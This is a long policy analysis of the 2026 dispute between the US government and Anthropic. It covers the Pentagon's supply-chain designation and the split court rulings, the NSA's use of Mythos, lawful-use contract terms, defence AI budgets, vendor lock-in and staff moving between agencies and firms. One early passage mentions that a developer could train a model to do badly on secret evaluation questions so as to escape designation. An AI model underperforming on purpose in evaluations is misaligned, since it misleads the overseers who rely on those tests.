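The defensive argument for giving agencies early access is strong. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, which much of the government runs on. Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw on its first day and the manufacturer needs 20 days to fix it. If the government gets the model 30 days before everyone else, the fix is ready with 10 days to spare. If everyone gets it at once, attackers have 20 days to use the flaw. Critics of the administration accept much of this argument. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

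The NSA's offensive mission complicates this argument. Officials told the New York Times, which DiMolfetta cites, that the agency has also been evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A flaw in widely used software helps the agency's hackers only until it is repaired. So the agency has to decide whether to report each flaw to the manufacturer or keep it secret, and the benefit to hospitals and banks depends on how often it reports them.

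Some secrecy is also easy to justify. If officials published the details of a jailbreak, people would use it, and if they published the test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape designation. Even announcing that a particular model is under review might tell foreign spies which one to steal. These are reasons to withhold the method, the findings and perhaps the names of unreleased models, but not annual totals, the criteria for trusted partners or the rules for appeals, which would not help an attacker. In Fable's case, the restriction was public the same evening, and lawyers and reporters made the legal grounds public soon afterwards. Keeping the letter private protected, at most, what it said about the jailbreak, and Anthropic says it gave no specifics.

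Secrecy also creates a security risk. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Foreign customers who fear a cutoff can switch to Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot test before release or withdraw.

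## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over terms of use

The Pentagon tried to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain a little over three months before a Commerce Department letter took Fable 5 off the market. They disagreed over who sets the rules when the military uses a commercial model. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Because Anthropic sued, the government had to produce emails and internal memoranda that would otherwise have stayed private. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

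### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

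The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. As Lin explained in the order, Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. So the company could rely only on a contractual promise and whatever refusals it had trained into the model beforehand.

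In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to domestic surveillance mainly because of its effect on rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements,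 web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei acknowledged that some of this might be legal, but argued that the law had not caught up.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since the department would be treating Claude as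 both a danger and indispensable.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a cloud provider with a defence contract from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on.

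The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, its technology chief, wrote a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He also wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions and had become more hostile in the press. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

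Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which led to two different courts, and Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March.

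| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law, 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
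| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of 26 March, Judge Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation until she could decide the case. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire another company. The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during the war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February.

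In August Lin made her decision final. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that officials could not trust the company. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and Lin ruled for a few agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

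The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design. On this reading, the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials designate any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction they disliked.

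The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and Katsas did not dispute Lin's interpretation of the one in her case. But the rulings conflict on free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, since it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. Lin noted that the contested limits had been in force for two years without any mention of a security risk. Officials first raised that risk after the dispute became public, and they acted the day after Amodei's statement. She thought the continued negotiations showed that officials did not really fear the company and wanted to make an example of it.

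Lin's explanation fits the February announcements better, because a department that merely disliked a contract term had no need to forbid its suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, which the failed negotiation is enough to explain.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once. That win lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other federal agencies may still buy it. Contractors don't know how far the bar extends. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract.

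The financial damage looks smaller than Anthropic had feared. The company had told Lin that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. But Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the valuation is weak evidence of the harm they would have caused.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning, since National Law Review points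 out that any software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment or send out an update might now meet the definition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 5 December.

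### Mythos at the NSA

The government was asking for Anthropic's newest model while government lawyers were calling the company untrustworthy. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, on 7 April and briefed several agencies on it. Ten days later, Amodei discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin's order cites news reports from around that time that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model. By then, her injunction had lifted Trump's ban, which had applied to NASA, but the second designation still applied throughout the Defense Department, including the NSA.

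Installing the new model may not have broken any rule. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic said it had committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers, so some of the work may not have counted as procurement. Even so, it is odd to install a new model from a supplier that is being phased out. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

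A possible explanation is that searching for software flaws is different from running a battle. An agency can check a suspected flaw before acting on it, but a commander may have no time to work around a refusal. Michael seems to have meant something like this in May when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment". But the distinction weakens an argument the D.C. Circuit accepted. The judges credited Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each use of Claude, yet the government was deciding use by use with Mythos.

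The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael was less categorical on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's first day of trading. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he still called the company a supply-chain risk and, when asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, said that it did not for war or supply-chain work, or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out using it for cyber defence, and he did not mention the NSA.

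The evidence for the theory of vendor lock-in is mixed. The government punished a supplier whose product its agencies valued, but it gave itself six months to find replacements, and CNBC, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

### The terms other developers accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It published part of the contract the next day. The excerpt lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with existing law and safety procedures. It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's second limit but binds the Pentagon only to rules that already applied.

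Critics objected that the clauses on surveillance had the same weakness, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added new ones. Under these, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban covers personal data the government buys. OpenAI's Sam Altman also said that the NSA and other defence intelligence agencies would need a further agreement to use the models.

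On paper, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic on surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave room for argument about data on Americans that an agency collects incidentally. Still, the amendment suggests the Pentagon could accept a written limit on surveillance, which fits Michael's email of 4 March better than his memorandum of two days earlier.

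OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, since it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and has security-cleared engineers supporting them. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, running a filter that blocks the task presumably does too, so OpenAI avoids designation only as long as officials choose not to impose it.

The other agreements are less public. In February xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google's classified contract allowed "any lawful government purpose". The contract apparently stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which is weaker than prohibiting those uses. It also apparently gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.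 In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. It did not publish the contracts, so outsiders cannot compare their exceptions.

In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He apologised for the tone and said that the memo did not reflect his considered views.

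### What "lawful" leaves open

A lawful-use clause prohibits plainly illegal conduct and may give a supplier grounds to complain about it. The clause adds little where the law is silent or disputed, as it is on both of Anthropic's exceptions.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's past movements from a phone company. Government lawyers have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to location data anyone can buy from a broker. Suppose an agency bought such data on a million people and used an AI model to identify everyone who had attended a particular protest. If it is lawful to buy one person's data, no clear rule makes it unlawful to buy a million people's. Until recently, sorting through that many records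 would have taken too much labour to be practical.

In practice the agency's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows how long a doubtful legal interpretation can last. A secret court approved the programme from 2006 under a 2001 statute, and the public learned of it only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. Under a contract limited to lawful purposes, the NSA could have used a supplier's model to analyse those records for all nine years.

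The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The laws of war also apply. They require attacks to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but they do not specify how reliable a machine must be before an army trusts it with those judgements. If a contract requires only that uses be lawful, its limits loosen whenever the law does. OpenAI says its contract avoids this by referring to the rules as they stood when it signed.

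### Private refusal and public authority

Hegseth presented the dispute as a matter of civilian control, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government, makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

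The best evidence for that view is Michael's testimony about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack should not have to depend on an executive answering the phone. Lin read the exchange as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

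Anthropic holds that a supplier may decline to sell a product for uses it thinks are unsafe or contrary to people's rights. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His case is strong on autonomous weapons, because a developer that has tested a model knows where it fails. The company has no special expertise in surveillance, however, and its view that some lawful surveillance is incompatible with democracy was a political judgement that nobody elected it to make for the country.

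However, a company that refuses to sell does not impose its judgement on the country as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon's argument becomes stronger the harder Claude is to replace, or if every leading developer refuses the same use. It is also stronger against restrictions that a company builds in without telling the customer. The government's lawyers eventually said they were worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own values. Lin pointed out that this worry would have remained even if Anthropic had signed everything the Pentagon asked for.

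Despite Hegseth's language, the dispute is better evidence about oversight than about whether soldiers obey civilians, since it had civilians on both sides. Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the law required, but his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered. Anthropic received Michael's memorandum only after suing. A smaller supplier might not have been able to fight in two courts for nine months, and the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms left no comparable record. The case cannot show what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude. The undisputed facts include no plan for mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic could not have seen one being carried out.

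Since June, NSPM-11 has required agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, so the next company to refuse may lose its contracts without a public dispute. That possibility supports a third view, that neither a company's terms nor an agency's discretion is a good substitute for legislation. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who expects AI governance to remain improvised until Congress acts, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A contract binds only one supplier and can be amended over a weekend, and a secretary can change a Pentagon directive. A statute would bind every agency and supplier, and legislators would have to defend it in public.

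Congress came close to legislating on surveillance in 2024, when the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the bill did not become law. Legislation also has risks. A rule about autonomous weapons that suits today's models could be obsolete in a few years, and Congress might authorise the surveillance that Anthropic opposes. The company could still decline to take part, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up with AI.

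## Spending, contracts and staff moves as measures of dependence

The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so it evidently could not drop the product immediately. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, so the two sides depended on each other unequally. The obvious measure of a company's dependence is the share of its revenue that comes from security agencies. An agency's dependence is harder to measure, because even a cheap product can be very hard to replace. The relevant measure is the cost and delay of changing suppliers, which budget documents don't list.

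### The $46 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. The AI part is often given as $58.5 billion, but according to *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that figure also includes a programme to link the armed forces' command systems. Its largest item is $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirms that item, listing $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". It also lists $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence, a programme whose details are classified, and $500 million for demonstration projects, for a total of $48.9 billion.

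Most of the money would buy data centres and chips rather than models. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan, probably part of the $46 billion, for secure, government-owned data centres filled with AI supercomputers. The Pentagon's whole AI request for 2025 was $1.8 billion, about a twenty-fifth of the $46 billion, though the comparison is rough because the department keeps changing what it counts as AI.

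Owning the computers would make the military less dependent on the cloud companies that now host its data. But the military would still have to buy the chips and license the models. The request also sets aside money for facilities that contractors would own and run.

By 5 December Congress had granted none of the $46 billion. The department had put all of it in the $350 billion "mandatory" part of its request, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, Congress would provide through reconciliation instead of the regular spending bills. Reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed the money without Democratic votes. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* quotes House appropriators who called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". They objected to paying for recurring purchases through a separate process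 with its own timetable and committees. Chile's copper law also kept military money out of the regular budget. The sums were far smaller, but Chile's Congress did not vote on them, whereas American legislators would have voted on this money once.

In November Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request back into the regular bill to make funding more predictable, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities that would benefit, but not the AI data centres. On 2 December President Trump insisted that his defence total "cannot be cut!", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that three days later his budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that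 the reconciliation bill had probably reached a dead end, but still hoped to achieve the total by "different vehicles".

Whatever else Congress has failed to check, it still decides whether the military gets its own AI data centres, and funding for them may be hard to secure. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that a stopgap bill will fund the Pentagon for the whole year. Stopgap bills normally continue existing programmes and forbid new ones. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* found that the procurement part of the AI infrastructure programme had no money in 2025 or 2026, so it would probably get nothing under a stopgap.

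### What the contracts are worth

Headlines about defence contracts usually give the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend. The amount it has obligated, meaning legally committed to pay, can be far smaller. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, list both. They combined public procurement records with interviews of AI and defence experts, and compared growth among the 100 contractors with the largest defence revenues in 2025. Some of the biggest contracts they found are these:

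| Contract | Start | Ceiling | Obligated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: software for the whole Army | July 2025 | $10 billion | $71 million | 0.7% |
| Palantir: Maven Smart System | June 2024 | $1.275 billion | $293 million | 23% |
| Palantir: Army data platform | December 2019 | $571 million | $550 million | 96% |
| Anduril: augmented-reality headsets | April 2025 | $22 billion | $139 million | 0.6% |
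| Anduril: drone and missile defences for special forces | January 2022 | $968 million | $906 million | 94% |

Spending has nearly reached the ceiling on the older contracts but has barely begun on the newer ones. A ceiling is therefore a better measure of what officials hope to buy than of present dependence. The Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir, for example, runs for ten years and replaced 75 separate contracts.

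Palantir's defence revenue rose from $15 million in fiscal year 2011 to $903 million in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025 its median annual growth was 54%, the fifth fastest of the 100 contractors. Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and surveillance systems, came first with 143%. Both are still small next to Lockheed Martin, which took in $76 billion in 2025, 84 times as much as Palantir.

Palantir reported total revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, so the defence contracts in the study accounted for roughly a fifth of it. The real share is probably higher, because public databases leave out classified contracts and don't always show who made the software when the government buys through a reseller. Governments of all kinds supply more than half of Palantir's revenue, which is enough to classify it as a defence-linked firm.

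The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers were small relative to the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three companies and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly over Anthropic's two-year term, the full amount would be $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026. The same $100 million would be less than 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which the company put at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The sum is trivial for Google. The later agreements for classified networks could be larger, but nobody has published their value.

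### Palantir's platform and the data inside it

The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir comes from the company's position between the military and its data. It has little to do with the size of the bill, since $903 million would have been less than 0.1 percent of the department's trillion-dollar budget in fiscal year 2026.

The Maven Smart System collects satellite images, drone footage, sensor readings and purchased data, and supplies AI tools that turn them into lists of possible targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to sort drone footage with software. Google was the main partner until it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid to develop the system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The system's tools include language models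 from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the newer drone firms that Toh and Ayoub discuss, Saildrone and Shield AI, also rely on Palantir for key components, so Palantir can benefit even when a competitor wins the contract.

Ownership matters to oversight because the military can't show inspectors information it has no right to see. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that deals with Silicon Valley, asked vendors to fill in worksheets about how they tested their AI and prevented tampering. The unit's own review a year later found that contractors often left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon had neither the staff nor the tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

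A more recent case is a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others built for the Army. Toh and Ayoub cite a September 2025 Army memo that found "critical deficiencies" in it. Because the system was a black box, the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. If so, the episode is partly reassuring, because someone in the Army examined the system closely enough to find them.

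The Pentagon increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created in 1989 to attract organisations that didn't normally work for the military. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. They are faster than ordinary contracts, but they exempt the supplier from certifying its costs and let it keep more of the rights to what the government paid it to develop. The 2025 agreements with the four frontier developers were of this type.

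The Pentagon now has fewer people to test what it buys. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and ended its contractor support. The office oversees 268 systems, some of which contain a great deal of AI. The department has also hired Scale AI, which supplies it with language models and training data, to help design the tests for military language models. Hiring the company may be the only way to get the expertise quickly, but Scale AI has a commercial interest in what the tests measure.

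The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on military AI, and its study's choice of examples reflects that. The study's contract figures are easy to check against public records. Its claim that proprietary systems weaken oversight rests on fewer cases, mostly ones that officials had already found and written up. These cases may omit the worst failures because nobody could see them, and they also omit successes, since a classified system that works well rarely leads to a public memo.

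### When a buyer stays with a bad deal

Vendor lock-in makes a supplier's terms hard to refuse, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a supplier worsens its terms by $30 million a year for an agency that expects to need the product for three more years. Staying would cost the agency an extra $90 million, while moving to a competitor would cost $120 million in new software, retraining and security approvals, so the agency stays. It would save money by leaving only if the worse terms cost it more than $40 million a year.

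"Worse terms" could mean a higher price, slower repairs or a refusal to hand over test data. An agency that accepts such a refusal for financial reasons becomes less able to answer questions from Congress.

Whether the agency should leave its supplier depends on how far ahead it looks. Over five years, staying would cost $150 million and leaving $120 million, so it ought to leave. But most of the $120 million would be due at the start, and an official working within one annual budget will compare it with the $30 million saved that year. Annual budgets, though good for oversight in other ways, can therefore keep an agency with a poor supplier.

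Keeping a second supplier ready limits how much an agency can lose to the first. Suppose the agency spends $10 million a year keeping a competitor's product approved and ready, and this cuts the cost of switching to $50 million. The agency would now leave if the first supplier's terms worsened by $30 million a year, because the extra $90 million over three years would exceed the cost of switching. The most it could lose to the first supplier over that period falls from $120 million to $50 million, in return for $30 million spent on the alternative. This is a good argument for NSPM-11's requirement that agencies buy from several suppliers. The argument is weaker for Maven, because having several models inside one company's platform does not provide a second platform.

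The military does change suppliers. By 2023 the Army had spent about $1.5 billion on Microsoft's headset programme without getting a version it wanted to use, and in 2025 it moved the programme to Anduril. Palantir took Google's place in Project Maven. But the headset had disappointed and Google had left, so neither case shows how the Pentagon would treat a product that worked well but came on bad terms.

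### Taking Claude out

The removal of Claude is closer to such a test. The military was using a product it valued, and its leaders decided to give it up over the terms. The removal began in March 2026, when Reuters reported that military users were finding it difficult. The department's deadline was 1 September, but on 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified AI work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The classified migration therefore missed the deadline, probably by several weeks. Officials described a fast-tracked migration and the first wide use of frontier models tuned for the military.

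About seven months is quick for a defence programme, and the country was at war for part of it. That supports the view that swapping one language model for another is far easier than swapping fighter jets. It is less clear what the replacement cost and whether it works as well. In late October, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute, although it was relying more on OpenAI. Emil Michael's answer on television in November also left it unclear whether some offices still used Claude.

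Nobody has published an estimate of the switching cost, so this case doesn't provide real numbers for the example, but it does show that the decision isn't purely financial. Hegseth was willing to pay an unknown amount to avoid a supplier's conditions, so a supplier that expects an agency to choose the cheaper option may be wrong. A Pentagon attempt to leave Palantir would be more informative, but the Pentagon has shown no wish to leave.

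### People who move between agencies and firms

Dependence can also come from people who have worked for both security agencies and AI companies. General Paul Nakasone led the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024. That June he joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. OpenAI said his knowledge of cybersecurity would help it protect its systems, which is plausible, since foreign intelligence services would like to steal them. A 2017 law bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department for two years but does not stop them from joining a company's board.

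Overseers make similar moves. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, left Congress in 2024 and became head of Palantir's defence business. Such moves were common long before AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that 14 large defence contractors employed more than 1,700 recent former Pentagon officials in 2019.

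More people from technology companies have taken government roles under the second Trump administration. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They advise the Army on its AI strategy and on how soldiers can use the technology. The Army says they take no part in its contracts with companies, but Toh and Ayoub argue that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to buy more from their firms.

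Toh and Ayoub also list eight senior appointees from defence technology firms or their investors. Several have jobs that bear directly on the subject:

- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was a managing director at Scale AI. NSPM-11 makes him one of the two officials who must hear when an agency keeps a supplier it should have dropped.
- Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies.
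- Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, came from Anduril. He promised to give up his remaining shares and to stay out of most matters affecting the company.
- General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, moved in both directions. He had left the Air Force and become a partner at an investor in defence technology before Trump brought him back.

These links prove that some people have access, and those people probably understand the other side's problems and share some of its assumptions. But the links don't prove that any decision changed. The dates can count against the idea that the links led to the contracts. Anduril took over the $22 billion headset contract in April 2025, five months before the Senate confirmed Obadal. Palantir's $10 billion agreement came about a month after Sankar's commission, which is more suspicious, but the Army already had 75 contracts with the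 company, and Palantir's defence sales had been rising for over a decade. A background at a leading developer doesn't guarantee influence either, as Collin Burns came from Anthropic and lasted four days at CAISI.

Better evidence would show that an official with ties to a firm took part in a decision about it, and that the firm then did better than similar companies without such ties. For most of these people, the public record doesn't show whether they took part in such decisions. Congress could ask for that information, since recusal agreements are written down and attendance records for meetings must exist. The Army Reserve officers deserve the most attention because they advise on the demand for the technology but stay out of the contracts, so a conflict-of-interest rule that covers only contracts would miss their influence.

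Lobbying is easier to count. In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million on it, about double its 2020 total, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed spent $11.7 million. Palantir's lobbying spending equalled about 0.5% of its defence revenue, roughly thirty times Lockheed's 0.015%. This comparison overstates the gap because Palantir also lobbies other parts of government, but its lobbying is still large for its size.

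### How independent the developers are

There is a good case that frontier developers depend little on the Pentagon, because commercial customers pay for nearly all of their work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis by a military lawyer, starts from the premise that governments funded most earlier military technologies, whereas private industry develops AI mainly for civilian buyers, so the Pentagon has to attract companies that can do without it. Bowne surveyed AI firms of various sizes and then interviewed some of their leaders. The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

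Bowne finished his research before the language-model boom was fully under way, and revenue figures since then have strengthened his point. A company that gets less than 1% of its income from a customer can afford to lose that customer, as Anthropic showed. The Pentagon also has several suppliers to choose from, so on this reading neither side has captured the other. By May 2026 it had agreements for classified networks with seven companies, although some of these sell chips or cloud services rather than frontier models.

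The argument is convincing for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic if it is limited to revenue. It fits Palantir and Anduril badly, and it might not fit a smaller developer whose first big customer was the Army. It could also weaken if government spending grew. The $46 billion funding request is more than twice OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. If Congress approves money on that scale, the companies that supply the chips and run the data centres will have much more to lose by refusing the government.

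Having several suppliers also protects the Pentagon more than the public. If one company refuses to support some use of its model, the department can turn to another. This is good for civilian control, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on what the agencies do.

Revenue also doesn't measure the government's other powers over a company. The broadest measures against Anthropic threatened its sales to other customers, and the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without cancelling any contract. A developer with a tiny defence business can therefore still have strong reasons to keep the security agencies happy.

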